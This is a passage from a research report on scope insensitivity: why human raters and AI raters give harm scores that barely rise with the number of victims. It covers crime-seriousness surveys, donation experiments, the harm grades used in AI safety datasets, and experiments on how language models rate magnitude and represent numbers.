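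The non-fatal bombings are stranger, because injuring twenty people scored lower than injuring one. The Bureau of Justice Statistics suggests that people who rated one of these crimes may not have seen the other. The same explanation may apply to polluting a city's water, which scored 13.0 when the description mentioned no victims but only 6.9 when it said that one person had become mildly ill. When the description gave no outcome, people may have imagined something worse than a mild illness.

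### What open-ended numbers measure

Normandeau's study gives reason to doubt that a person who scores one crime twice as high as another thinks it is twice as serious. He repeated the last stage of Sellin and Wolfgang's work with 232 French Canadian students in Montreal and compared their answers with those of 105 students in Philadelphia. When the value of a theft rose from $5 to $5,000, the score rose about threefold in Philadelphia, from 22.09 to 69.13, and about fourteenfold in Montreal, from 3.18 to 43.95. If the score is modelled as a power of the value stolen, the exponents are 0.17 for Philadelphia and 0.38 for Montreal.

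Normandeau concludes that concern about seriousness grows faster in Montreal, but the students there may have just used a wider range of numbers. A single power function linked the two cities' scores across the whole list of crimes, including robbery, assault and rape. If the students had differed only in their views about theft, the gap should have appeared mainly in the scores for theft.

Wegener's findings in *Category-rating and magnitude estimation scaling techniques* fit this explanation. He tested many kinds of judgement and found that magnitude scales, on average, had the properties of a *logarithmic interval scale*, on which raising every score to the same power leaves the information in the scores unchanged. The scores can show that one step is larger than another, but not that twenty deaths are 1.64 times as bad as one.

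On this reading, the scores still respond weakly to the number of deaths. The score for a bombing rose 1.79-fold from no injuries to one death and 1.64-fold from one death to twenty, so the first death raised it by a larger factor than the next nineteen combined. Raising all the scores to the same power would change both factors but leave the first larger.

*Problems with So-Called “Direct” Scaling* (1982) treats magnitude estimates as only an ordering. When experimenters ask for ratios, people seem to judge the difference between two items and then convert it into a number that sounds like a ratio. *Social Psychophysical Measurement* (1986) reports two experiments in which 292 students judged the seriousness of crimes and the importance of values. Magnitude estimation was slightly less reliable than category scales and slightly worse at telling items apart.

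People may therefore be making much the same judgement under both methods and expressing it differently. Based on their data, Sellin and Wolfgang expected the category rating of a crime to rise by a fixed number of points each time its magnitude estimate was multiplied by a given factor. Combined with the power law, this means that a category rating should rise by the same number of points for every tenfold increase in harm.

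Ratings that rise in this way distinguish larger harms from smaller ones until they reach the top of the scale. Suppose a rater gives one death a score of 0 and adds a point for each tenfold increase. On a scale from 0 to 6, a million deaths gets the top score, and so does ten million. If one death already scores 4, a hundred deaths gets the top score. An open-ended scale helps mainly because it leaves more room at the top, not because its numbers measure how many times worse one harm is than another.

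Raters can avoid numbers by comparing items in pairs. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, L. L. Thurstone used this approach to place nineteen offences, from vagrancy to homicide, on a single scale. He wanted to measure the gaps between offences, such as the large one that most people would see between murder and smuggling and the small one between smuggling and bootlegging. His general method, like the Bradley–Terry model, infers these gaps from how often people disagree. It needs no modulus, and its scale has no fixed top. But if everyone agrees that a thousand deaths and ten million deaths are both worse than ten, these comparisons don't show which gap is larger.

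### Numbers without a comparison

Christopher Hsee, who worked on the panda experiment, used the term *evaluability* for how easily people can tell whether a value is good or bad when they see it by itself. In his best-known example, people considered two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary would pay more for the one that looked new, because a torn cover is easy to recognise as a defect but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. People who saw both could compare the numbers of entries, and they would pay more for the dictionary with 20,000.

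The number of deaths in a disaster may be just as hard to evaluate by itself.

The mock jurors showed a milder form of this problem. Each judged one case alone before seeing the other nine. Sunstein and colleagues found that people tended to rate a case nearer the middle of the scale when they saw it alone. When they could compare cases, serious ones seemed more serious and mild ones milder. The effect was much smaller than the disagreement over dollars, but it matters for training because judging cases alone pulls ratings of large and small harms towards each other.

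When people understand a quantity and can compare two values of it, even a category scale can record a modest difference. Li and colleagues asked people to rate how expensive a hotel room was at $138 and at $344 on a scale from 1 to 9, and the average ratings were 3.9 and 8.0. The researchers excluded 25 of their 199 participants for rating the cheaper room as more expensive, which widened the gap, but it is still large for prices that differ by a factor of 2.5. Most adults have paid for many hotel rooms, whereas few have comparable experience of death tolls.

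People learn about death tolls largely from the news, and Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara proposed in 2009 that this shapes how sensitive they are to the number of deaths. On their account, people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they can remember. Events that kill a few people are far more common than events that kill thousands. A rise from 10 deaths to 1,000 therefore exceeds the tolls of many remembered events, while a rise from 100,000 to 101,000 exceeds almost no others, although it adds slightly more deaths. The account explains diminishing sensitivity without assuming that people value later deaths less.

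Olivola and Sagara tested the idea by changing which death tolls people saw before they chose between certain and uncertain losses of life, and this changed how willing people were to take risks. They also found differences between countries that matched how often people there hear of disasters with many deaths. If they are right, a rater's sensitivity to the number of victims depends partly on the other items in the batch. A rater who has spent the morning on replies that could hurt one or two people would have little basis for distinguishing ten thousand victims from ten million.

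### Thousands, millions and billions

Some people also misjudge the numbers themselves. David Landy and colleagues asked American adults to mark where large numbers belong on a line that runs from one thousand to one billion. One million belongs about a thousandth of the way from the left end. About half of the participants spaced the numbers correctly. Nearly all the others put one million close to the middle and spaced numbers evenly within each half, as if the words "thousand", "million" and "billion" marked equal steps.

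A rater who makes this mistake could care equally about every victim and still give ratings that hardly rise with the number of victims. Such a rater places a million about halfway between a thousand and a billion on a number line, although the distance from a million to a billion is a thousand times the distance from a thousand to a million. Participants who placed numbers this way were also more optimistic about imaginary policies that would barely reduce a large problem.

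Christina Boyce-Jacino and colleagues (2022) ran four studies of government spending and found a partial remedy for people's trouble with amounts in the millions and billions. When the researchers scaled the amounts down to thousands or less, people ranked expenses more accurately and responded more to the ratios between them. Rescaling also affected which programmes people chose to fund.

Dividing the numbers is harder to do with victims than with budgets. Dividing every budget by a million preserves the ratios, and nobody minds that the figures are no longer literal. But ten million deaths divided by a million is ten deaths, which a rater may well treat as a small accident. Stating deaths as a share of the population avoids this problem but may create another. The students who rated aid to refugee camps seem to have responded to the share of a problem that a rescue would solve, so raters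 might judge the same number of deaths to be worse in a small country than in a large one.

### Ways of asking that restore sensitivity

Giving people reference examples makes their answers more consistent. Michael Saks and colleagues asked people to set compensation for pain and suffering. Some learned the average award for similar injuries, some learned the range that covered 80% of such awards, and some read about four similar cases and what the victims received. Sunstein and colleagues report that these aids greatly reduced the variation between answers.

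Ratings can vary less without being more sensitive to size. The crime survey gave everyone the same reference, the stolen bicycle, and the score for a fatal bombing still rose only 1.64-fold for twenty times as many deaths. From one example, people learn what score one harm should get, but not how fast scores should rise as the harm grows. Two examples with different numbers of victims would show them, but then the researcher would have decided how much worse the larger harm is, and the ratings would partly reflect that decision.

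An example figure can also pull people's answers towards it. In experiments with mock jurors, larger demands by the injured person led to larger awards. Sunstein (2024) says in *The outrage heuristic* that an upper limit and verbal labels for points on the scale also bring people's answers closer together. Both make agreement easier by narrowing the choices, so they don't help people distinguish between harms already rated at the top of the scale.

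Group discussion spread punishment ratings further apart and almost always raised dollar awards in a study of about 3,000 mock jurors that Sunstein describes. People first gave a punishment rating from 0 to 8 or a dollar award, and then agreed on a verdict in groups of six. The groups punished serious cases more severely than their median member had, and mild cases more leniently. In a case about a defective yacht that nearly drowned a man, the median individual award was $450,000 and the median group award was $1 million. In 27% of the groups, the verdict was at least as high as the highest award any member had proposed beforehand.

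Discussion seems to strengthen whatever view people already hold. If they start out equally outraged by harm to ten people and harm to ten million, discussion may raise both ratings by the same amount.

Showing people several harms together makes the numbers easier to evaluate and seems to reduce their reliance on feeling. Moche and colleagues note that people prefer to help a single victim mostly when they judge each appeal separately, and that people who see both appeals usually prefer to help more victims. Similarly, the students who compared three medical treatments ranked them by the number of lives saved, even though the requirements they had set earlier implied the opposite ranking.

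Seeing harms together mainly improves the order in which people rate them. It may also exaggerate how much people normally care about size, because two descriptions that differ only in a number strongly suggest that the number should matter. An improvement that lasts only while the alternatives are on the screen may be of little use to a rater who normally has to judge one reply at a time.

The comparison also has to include cases of other kinds. Sunstein argues that people judge how outrageous a case is relative to others of the same kind, and so produce a pattern of judgements that they would reject if they saw all the cases together. A rater who compares one dangerous chemistry answer with another may rank the two well and still score a small chemical accident as high as a war.

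**Unit asking** is Hsee and colleagues' name for asking people about one child before asking about the whole group, which gives them a comparison without a second case. In the last of their five studies, Moche and colleagues tested whether this makes people more sensitive to the size of the group. They told about 2,000 Americans that a kindergarten wanted Christmas presents for either 20 or 200 poor children. Half the participants first said what they would give to a smaller number of children, either one or five.

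| Method | Average for 20 children | Average for 200 children | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group question only | $38.94 | $74.98 | 1.9-fold |
| Smaller number first | $62.92 | $203.67 | 3.2-fold |

The difference between the amounts people offered for 20 and 200 children was not statistically significant without the extra question, but was significant and much larger with it. Even then, the amounts were far from proportional to the number of children, at $3.15 per child for the group of 20 and $1.02 per child for the group of 200.

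The averages call for some caution because the donations were hypothetical and had no upper limit. Among people who answered about a smaller number first, offers for 200 children had a standard deviation of $931, more than four times the average, so a few very large offers probably account for much of the increase. In their original work, Hsee and colleagues also found that unit asking raised real donations in a field experiment, but they did not test there how gifts changed with the size of the group.

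It is also unclear whether unit asking reveals what people think the larger group is worth. Participants who first considered five children then offered the whole group $174.36 on average, while those who first considered one child offered an average of $92.58. Someone with a settled view of what each child's present is worth should reach the same total either way. The first answer seems to act partly as an anchor, a number that pulls the next answer towards it, so the researcher's choice of starting group affects how generous people appear.

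Unit asking would be harder to use with the category scales on which raters often score replies. A donor who offers $5 for one child can offer $50 or $500 for the group, but a rater who gives one death 5 out of 6 has only one point left for all larger death tolls. The method would need an open-ended scale, or a category scale whose labels reserve most of the range for harms to many people.

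## What harm labels in language-model datasets record

None of the donors, students and mock jurors in these experiments judged a language model's output. A non-exhaustive search of research papers found no study in which raters judged replies that differed only in the number of people harmed. The available evidence comes from harmful requests, replies and stories that researchers graded for other purposes, such as building filters and safety tests.

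### The nearest study

The closest match is *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), in which the language model GPT-4 wrote 117 stories about harm from AI-generated news, then rewrote each one as if a law required labels on AI-made content. In the study, 234 people in the United States each read three stories in both versions. They rated the severity of every story from 1 to 5. Separately, they rated how many people such harm could affect, from 1 for "a small number of people" to 5 for "the majority of people in society".

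The original stories averaged 3.66 for severity and 3.79 for the number of people affected. The law lowered the severity score by 0.38 and the score for people affected by 0.23. The researchers did not vary a stated number of victims, so people had to guess how widely a harm might spread. The scores therefore can't show whether more victims would have made a story seem more severe.

One story was about a reader called Mary, who felt unable to leave an echo chamber of partisan AI-written news. People rated its severity 4.67 out of 5 on average, which leaves a third of a point for worse harms such as wars and epidemics. The researchers gave no example of an extremely severe harm because they wanted people to follow their intuition. People who read only about news had little reason to reserve the top of the scale for mass deaths.

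Asking about severity and numbers separately still helps, because a developer can later combine the two answers in whatever way seems right. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) gives an AI rater similar questions and tells it to "keep axes independent". Its instructions base the score for emotional harm on depth and persistence, and leave the number of people to the other score. Several safety datasets instead use a single grade, which has to cover both how badly each victim suffers and how many victims there are.

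### What the top grade contains

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) grades harm from 0 to 3, on a scale that later datasets have reused. The dataset contains 265,000 pairs of questions and answers that people and AI raters labelled together. Grade 1 covers slight discomfort and other minor effects, grade 2 covers serious damage to individuals, including death, and grade 3 covers harm to groups, such as "large-scale casualties".

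The definitions partly account for how many people an act harms. In the public health examples, an act that might cause "a few deaths" gets a 2, while serious illness across one large city and the release of a virus that causes a global pandemic both get a 3.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, reused these labels to test what reward models learn. They froze each reward model, trained a small classifier on its internal representation of a reply, and measured how often the classifier predicted the right harm label. They merged grades 2 and 3 for the harder version of the test, and grades 1, 2 and 3, which they describe as similar in meaning, for the easier version. The classifier for one reward model reached 87.3% on the harder version. Even a perfect result would not show that a reward model can tell one death from a pandemic, because both have the same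 label in the test.

*MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of requests that combine text with an image, uses a longer scale. The AI model GPT-4o scored the harm behind each request from 0 to 10. Minor, reversible harm gets 1 to 3, irreversible but nonlethal harm gets 4 to 6, and lethal or catastrophic harm gets 7 to 10.

The table applies these definitions to four harms.

| Harm | 0–3 scale | Harder version with merged grades | 0–10 scale |
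|---|---|---|---|
| Slight discomfort | 1 | Minorly harmful | 1–3 |
| One death | 2 | Harmful | 7–10 |
| 1,000 deaths | 3 | Harmful | 7–10 |
| 1 billion deaths | 3 | Harmful | 7–10 |

Even a rater who knew every death toll and followed the definitions exactly would have to give both a thousand deaths and a billion deaths a 3 on the 0–3 scale, because both are large-scale casualties. A single death would be rated one point lower. Averaging the labels of more such raters would not distinguish a thousand deaths from a billion, because every label would be a 3. A reward model that learned these labels perfectly would treat those two harms as equal.

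On the 0–10 scale, the perfect rater has four scores for lethal harm, 7 to 10, but no rule for choosing among them. Suppose the rater divides the range from one death to eight billion evenly by ratio, so that each score covers about a 300-fold range. A 7 then covers up to about 300 deaths, an 8 up to about 90,000, a 9 up to about 27 million, and a 10 anything above that. A thousand deaths and a billion differ by two points, but thirty million and eight billion share a score. Another rater could give every lethal harm a 10 without breaking any rule.

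Shi and colleagues also report the average severity of each model's harmful replies, which treats the scores as cardinal. A model with two replies scored 5 (irreversible injury) therefore has the same average as a model with one reply scored 1 (trivial harm) and another scored 9 (death or massacre).

Some scales give their top grade to harms that are vivid rather than large. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines severity for pictures separately within each kind of harm, largely by how explicit the picture is. Raised fists count as minor violence, a scuffle as moderate, and one physical assault with visible injuries as severe. Photos of infidelity count as severe in the category of deception in personal relationships. A reward that used these grades across categories would penalise the infidelity photos as heavily as terrorist propaganda.

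Coarse grades can be adequate for a filter, which can block instructions for starting a pandemic and instructions for bombing a crowd without distinguishing how harmful each is. Ji and colleagues trained a filter on the PKU-SafeRLHF labels, and it separated safe from unsafe answers with 93% accuracy. It classified only 64% of the answers labelled severe as severe, so even the few distinctions in the labels were hard to learn. The coarseness matters more when a developer uses the grades to weigh one outcome against another.

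PKU-SafeRLHF also contains 166,800 comparisons between replies, which could in principle rank harms that share a grade. Language models wrote most of the questions, in sets of three that ranged from minor to severe harm. But, as in standard RLHF, each comparison is between two replies to the same question, so none compares replies to different questions in a set.

### A hundred raters and a hundred points

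In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) used a scale with more points. They asked 100 people in the United States to each rate the same 150 requests to an AI assistant from 0 to 100, imagining that the assistant gave a helpful and accurate answer. A question about today's weather in Seattle was the example for 0, and a question about how to traffic children across borders was the example for 100.

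The second example has the highest possible score, so even a request for help with an engineered pandemic could not be rated as more harmful. The scale has many lower scores, but the instructions only told people to choose among them according to their own values.

The researchers also did not design the requests to vary the number of victims. They had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write eleven versions of each of 5,692 existing requests, at harm levels from 0.0 to 1.0. To raise the level, DeepSeek-V3 could make a request more specific about a harmful use, hint at forbidden topics, or make it something that more people would find morally wrong. An algorithm then chose 150 of these versions, mostly from the middle levels.

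In one set about guns, the request at level 0.9 is about buying untraceable weapons in bulk and reselling them. The request at level 1.0 is for a step-by-step guide to smuggling and selling guns, which is more explicit but doesn't mention bulk and isn't larger in scale. The levels are also only ordinal, so they rank the requests but don't measure how far apart they are.

People's ratings broadly followed these levels, with a rank correlation of 0.59. Rank correlation compares only the order of the requests. The focus on middle levels probably lowered the correlation, because requests of similar harmfulness are harder to put in order. Even a correlation of 1 would not show whether the ratings were sensitive to the number of victims, because the levels do not measure that number.

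Li and colleagues then examined which features of a request predicted its ratings. People gave higher ratings to requests that involved imminent, tangible dangers, such as harm to children, self-harm and crime. Psychological and social harm predicted lower ratings. Together, the features explained about 27% of the variation in ratings.

Scope insensitivity could explain this pattern, since harm to a society can reach far more people than a single crime. But harm ratings also depend on how likely the harm is. Imminent harms are usually more certain than remote ones, so someone who cared equally about every victim could reasonably rate imminent harms higher. Psychological harm may also be milder for each victim. None of the features counted victims, so the analysis cannot separate these explanations.

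### The same request in different words

Ghafouri and colleagues used the PluriHarms ratings to check whether people give the same score to requests that mean the same thing. Software that measures similarity of meaning found only seven pairs of requests close enough for this check. The team judged three pairs to be equivalent and, in each of the other four, one request to be more harmful.

In 281 cases, the same person rated both requests in an equivalent pair. In 47 of these cases (16.7%), the two scores differed by more than 30 points.

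| Equivalent pair | Average for first wording | Average for second wording | Scores more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The largest gap came from someone who gave one of the reactor requests 100 and the other 0.

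The app and reactor pairs had similar shares of large gaps. In the app pair, some people preferred one wording and some the other, so the differences cancelled out and the averages were almost the same. In the reactor pair, however, the average dropped by 15 points, and collecting more ratings would not remove that bias.

Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the drop to surface wording. The first version includes the phrase "ignoring alarms", for example, while the second refers to suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms. But the first is also about how to increase reactivity rapidly, and the second about how to maximise power output, so some people may reasonably have thought the first was closer to sabotage. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the team acknowledges that others might disagree. They also surveyed 15 people, a very small sample for a claim about raters in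 general, and found a statistically significant shift in one of two reworded pairs.

#### Whether people were paying attention

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone would not explain the gaps, although it is a simpler explanation and the typical participant spent 65 minutes answering 60 questions about themselves and giving the 150 ratings. They report that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and rated unambiguous items consistently, and that the inconsistencies vary with the wording and the type of content.

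The Goldman Sachs pair supports part of this reply. Two numbers picked at random between 0 and 100 have a 49% chance of being more than 30 apart. If random answers caused all the large gaps for the Goldman Sachs pair, about one person in ten was answering at random. Those people would produce large gaps in only about 5% of cases on the other pairs, where the team found 22% and 24%. But a tired rater may see at a glance that a question about executives' degrees is harmless and still read a technical request about reactors too quickly, so low effort could explain some of the remaining gaps.

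#### What happens without the inconsistent raters

The team reports that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. To get a verdict, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random and counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". The paper's appendix gives smaller numbers for each comparison. Verdicts changed on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when the draws came only from the more consistent half of the raters, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Together these make 28 requests, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine them.

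The figure also depends on a different definition of inconsistency from the one used for the seven pairs. For each rater, the team measured how much scores varied among requests on the same theme, such as harm to children. It then divided this by the variation expected among the same number of requests drawn at random from everything that person rated. The team counted a low ratio as consistent and treated a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

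This measure can penalise raters for noticing differences in severity. Suppose five requests on one theme run from mild to extreme. One rater scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and spreads scores just as widely on other themes. Another scores all five 100 and gives low scores on other themes. The first rater's ratio is about 1 and the second's is 0, so the second counts as having more genuine preferences.

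The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements tend to be more lenient. The gap could also arise if many of the consistent raters gave high scores to almost everything on a dangerous theme. In that case, removing the less consistent raters might leave a developer with raters who distinguish less between small and large harms. The team says it does not yet know whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

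### Noise, wording and size

Ratings could be a poor guide to the size of a harm for three reasons, each of which needs a different test. They may be noisy, so that the same person gives the same item different scores on different occasions. They may respond to surface features, so that wording or vividness shifts them in a particular direction even when the harm is the same. They may also compress size, so that a much larger harm gets only a slightly higher rating.

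Noise is the easiest to find, because researchers only need to repeat an item. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot conversations. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The team examined 44 cases in which one person's scores for identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points. These cases show that noise exists, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is, because the team selected them for their large differences.

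Disagreement between people is weaker evidence of noise. In *Farsight* (2024), seven people rated how strongly they agreed that each harm an AI application might cause was severe. Agreement between the raters averaged 0.09, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Some of that disagreement may come from different values rather than careless answers, and Li and colleagues built their dataset to study this possibility. They found that people with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher harm ratings, although demographic and psychological traits on their own explained only about 2% of the variation.

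To detect whether raters respond to surface features, researchers need two wordings of the same harm and a difference in ratings that remains after averaging. The reactor pair is the clearest example in PluriHarms, though it is open to dispute. Grading rules for images can themselves cause this problem, since a rater who follows them correctly will give higher grades to more graphic images.

The other four PluriHarms pairs cannot show whether people compress size, because none of the differences between the paired requests was a number of victims. The requests differed in the age of the victims, the amount of graphic detail, the stated purpose and the range of information sought, and nobody can say how many points any of these should be worth. In three pairs, the request that the team considered worse averaged only 5 or 6 points more, even though one of those pairs contrasted children under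 12 with teenagers. In the fourth, a request for more kinds of personal information about pupils averaged 23 points more. The written definitions can show that a scale compresses size, because they put illness in one city and a global pandemic in the same grade.

On a scale with fixed ends, random answers can also pull average ratings together, which looks like compression. Suppose a fifth of raters answer at random, with an average of 50, and the rest give one harm 0 and another 100. The averages become 10 and 90, so the gap shrinks from 100 points to 80. An experiment that varied the number of victims would have to repeat some items to measure this effect. Random answers alone could not make the averages equal if the other raters still scored the larger harm higher.

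## Language models as raters of size

Language models have some advantages over people in judging size, since they have no household budget and do not get tired. But they learned to judge from human writing, which may have passed on people's weak response to large numbers. In the experiments so far, models respond very weakly to size when they rate one outcome at a time, and much more strongly when they rate several together. The most detailed of these experiments used money rather than harm to people.

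An informal test of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, had already shown this pattern. The experimenter described a problem that made each affected employee of a company lose one working day a week, and asked what percentage of revenue the company might reasonably spend on solving it. The experimenter asked each question in a new chat and varied the share of employees affected. The model's answer stopped changing once that share passed 25%. It also barely changed when the affected employees could not work at all, although that problem is about five times as large.

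The insensitivity disappeared when the experimenter asked all the questions in one chat, starting with the smallest share. The model could see its earlier answers and may have kept the new ones consistent with them. The test was quick and used one invented scenario, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

### Wins and losses rated alone

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, made the same comparison far more carefully. They told ten language models about a lottery with a 50% chance of winning or losing a stated sum, and had each model rate how that win or loss would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The twenty sums ranged from £0.20 to £12. In the main condition, each outcome had its own prompt, as in separate evaluation with people. Each model completed the task at least 30 times.

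The researchers then fitted the ratings to Stevens's power law, in which a rating is proportional to the size of the loss raised to an exponent. The nine models that had gone through *post-training*, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give replies people prefer, had exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. A loss 100 times larger would be rated 1.05 times as bad with the lowest exponent and 5.5 times as bad with the highest.

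The table gives the ratings that the published curves imply for the smallest and largest losses. The last three rows are for one model, kimi-k2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, under three conditions.

| Model | What the model could see | Exponent for losses | £0.20 loss | £12 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | One outcome | 0.01 | −29 | −31 |
| claude-sonnet-4.5 | One outcome | 0.13 | −14 | −24 |
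| llama-4-maverick | One outcome | 0.37 | −4 | −20 |
| kimi-k2.5 | One outcome | 0.17 | −12 | −23 |
| kimi-k2.5 | One outcome and its own earlier ratings | 0.53 | −5 | −47 |
| kimi-k2.5 | All outcomes | 0.87 | −1 | −51 |

The last figure falls just outside the scale because it comes from a fitted curve.

The ratings from gpt-4o-mini depend on whether there was a loss and hardly at all on its size, much like the judgements of people who value things by feeling. The model had another 20 points available for larger losses, so the end of the scale cannot explain this. None of the nine curves goes beyond about −35 for a £12 loss rated alone. Large harms have to share grades on the harm scales in the PKU-SafeRLHF and MME-Safety datasets, whereas these models left much of their scale unused.

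Marks and Vollberg call the models' response flatter than people's, but their benchmark for people, an exponent of 0.88, comes from choices between gambles, not ratings. In the American crime survey, where people could answer with any number, the exponents for fatal crimes were 0.17 and 0.23, well within the models' range. The two tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but the results are not clear evidence that models rating one item at a time are worse than people.

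Eight of the nine models also differed from people in rating a £1 win more strongly than a £1 loss. People doing the same task rate wins and losses about equally. Google's gemini-3-flash gave large wins the highest possible score but rated large losses only about halfway to the lowest. An AI rater with the same tendency might give too little weight to a harm when a reply also brings a benefit, though this study did not include ratings of harm to others.

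### Wins and losses rated together

Only kimi-k2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-5-nano also rated all the outcomes in a single prompt. Their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, close to the exponent of 1 that a straight line would have. A second experiment replaced the lottery with rises and falls in a share price. The exponents rose from 0.26–0.43 for outcomes rated alone to 0.98–0.99 for outcomes rated together.

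When the model rates everything together, it writes one long list of numbers, and this change of format alone might encourage it to spread its ratings out. The condition in which the model saw one new outcome along with its earlier ratings helps to rule this out, because it kept the original format and exponents in the lottery experiment still rose, to averages between 0.34 and 0.56. Runs of the same model differed widely, with ratings following a straight line in some and nearly a step in others.

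Kimi-k2.5 seems to have given the largest sum on the list a score near 50 and scaled the others in proportion. If the list had gone up to £1,200, the same method would have given a £12 loss half a point. The straight lines therefore do not necessarily reflect a stable estimate of how bad each loss was. Marks and Vollberg likewise conclude that the models construct their valuations when asked rather than retrieve stored ones.

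A model could also produce a straight line by copying each amount as its rating. The researchers checked for this and other faults. The checks flagged more than a negligible number of ratings only when gpt-5-nano rated everything together, and removing those ratings did not change the conclusions.

### The curve before preference training

The tenth model, Meta's llama-3.1-405b, was a *base model*, trained to predict text but not on human preferences. Its exponent was about 0.07. If this result holds up, a model's ratings can be almost flat before preference training begins. Flat ratings from a finished model would then be poor evidence that preference training had made it insensitive. An AI rater could also bring insensitivity into a reward even if no person had ever labelled harm for it.

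Marks and Vollberg call the base-model result preliminary. They used an older prompt that did not state the chance of winning, and the provider withdrew the model before they could repeat the test. They also had no post-trained version of the same model for comparison, so the result cannot show whether post-training makes the curve flatter or steeper.

These ratings differ greatly from judgements of harm. The largest sum was only 60 times the smallest, whereas ten million deaths is a million times ten deaths. Sums this small hardly matter to most people, and a person who loses £12 may reasonably feel much less than 60 times as bad as one who loses 20 pence. The models also reported their own supposed feelings about their own money. But an AI rater usually has to judge how harmful a reply would be to other people, which may require calculation more than feeling. When the same models had to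 choose between gambles, they mostly followed expected value.

### A test that newer models pass

There is some evidence that newer models respond to size in the right direction when they give advice. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave six models a published survey about water quality in three American river basins. Each model advised a household of four on whether to vote for a clean-up at a given annual tax. The researchers raised the tax from $20 to $3,000 and used the point where most votes became "no" as the model's willingness to pay on the household's behalf.

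In one test, the clean-up covered either the household's local watershed (the area that drains into its nearby rivers) or a region about 25 times larger that included it, so advising the household to pay less for the larger clean-up would be a mistake. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest of the six models, never made this mistake in the comparisons that the researchers could score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o made it in five out of eight. In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted "yes" every time, even when the tax was $3,000 on an income of $75,000, so its votes can't show whether size affected its answers.

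Like the tests that Carson counted in surveys of people, this one checks only the direction of the response, but Alexander and Kling also publish estimates of willingness to pay. For the smallest improvement, Claude Sonnet 5's was $1,155 for the local watershed and $1,463 for the whole region, a 27% rise for 25 times the area. GPT-5.6 Terra's rose by the same percentage. For people in the original survey, the amounts were $316 and $300.

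A household may reasonably care most about the water near its home, which would explain part of this. But Claude Sonnet 5 valued cleaning up one distant watershed at $462 when that was the whole clean-up, and adding an area the size of two dozen watersheds to the local clean-up raised its valuation by only $308. The estimates are noisy, and a household on $75,000 cannot pay for everything, but surveys of people show the same pattern. The newer models seem to have learned to value larger clean-ups more, but not to value each part consistently.

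### How models represent numbers

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called *hidden states*, which each of its layers updates in turn. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how far apart the hidden states for different quantities are, using 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in two small models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from the French company Mistral.

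The spacing was close to logarithmic, so that 10 was about as far from 100 as 100 was from 1,000. In the Llama layers where the pattern was clearest, logarithmic spacing explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, while even spacing explained 14% to 32%. A third model, from Alibaba, had the same kind of spacing. The base version of the Llama model showed the pattern at least as strongly as the version trained to follow instructions.

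The likely source of scope insensitivity in language models is the text they learn from. Cacioli counted six million whole numbers in web documents and found that small ones were far more common than large ones, in roughly the proportions that make a logarithmic code efficient. This resembles Olivola and Sagara's account of how people judge death tolls. The evidence is correlational, because nobody retrained a model on text with a different mix of numbers.

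If an AI rater's scores followed this logarithmic spacing, they would rise by the same number of points for every tenfold increase in harm, so the scores for ten deaths and ten million deaths would be far apart. The near-steps in the money ratings are much flatter than that, so logarithmic spacing alone does not explain them. If kimi-k2.5 and gpt-5-nano share this spacing, it did not prevent them from giving nearly proportional ratings to outcomes they saw together.

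The spacing may have little to do with a model's answers. The Mistral model had clear logarithmic spacing but did no better than chance at picking the larger of two numbers such as 47 and 83. Cacioli also altered the Llama model's hidden states along the direction that corresponds to larger numbers. Doing this in an early layer changed the model's comparisons slightly, and doing it in a later layer where the spacing was clearest hardly changed them at all.

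Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) directly measured the gap between models' hidden states and their answers in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*. They gave seven small open models pairs of numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, and asked which was larger. The models answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time (chance is 50%). The researchers then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states, and the probes picked the larger number 93% to 99% of the time.

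An AI rater could therefore represent the size of a harm accurately without using that information in its score. The evidence is indirect, since a probe can find information that the model never uses, and neither study probed a model while it was rating harm. The models also made mistakes only when the two numbers were in different notations, and GPT-4.1, a larger model, got 94% of these mixed pairs right. But descriptions of harm do mix forms. One reply may give the number of people harmed as 10,000,000, another as ten million, and another as a fifth of a country's population.

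Training can close much of the gap. Yuchi and colleagues trained the seven models on such comparisons, and the models' average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%. It reached 95% when they also trained the hidden states to separate larger numbers from smaller ones. The same approach might work for numbers of victims, but a developer would first have to decide what scores the model should give.

### When the numbering changes the score

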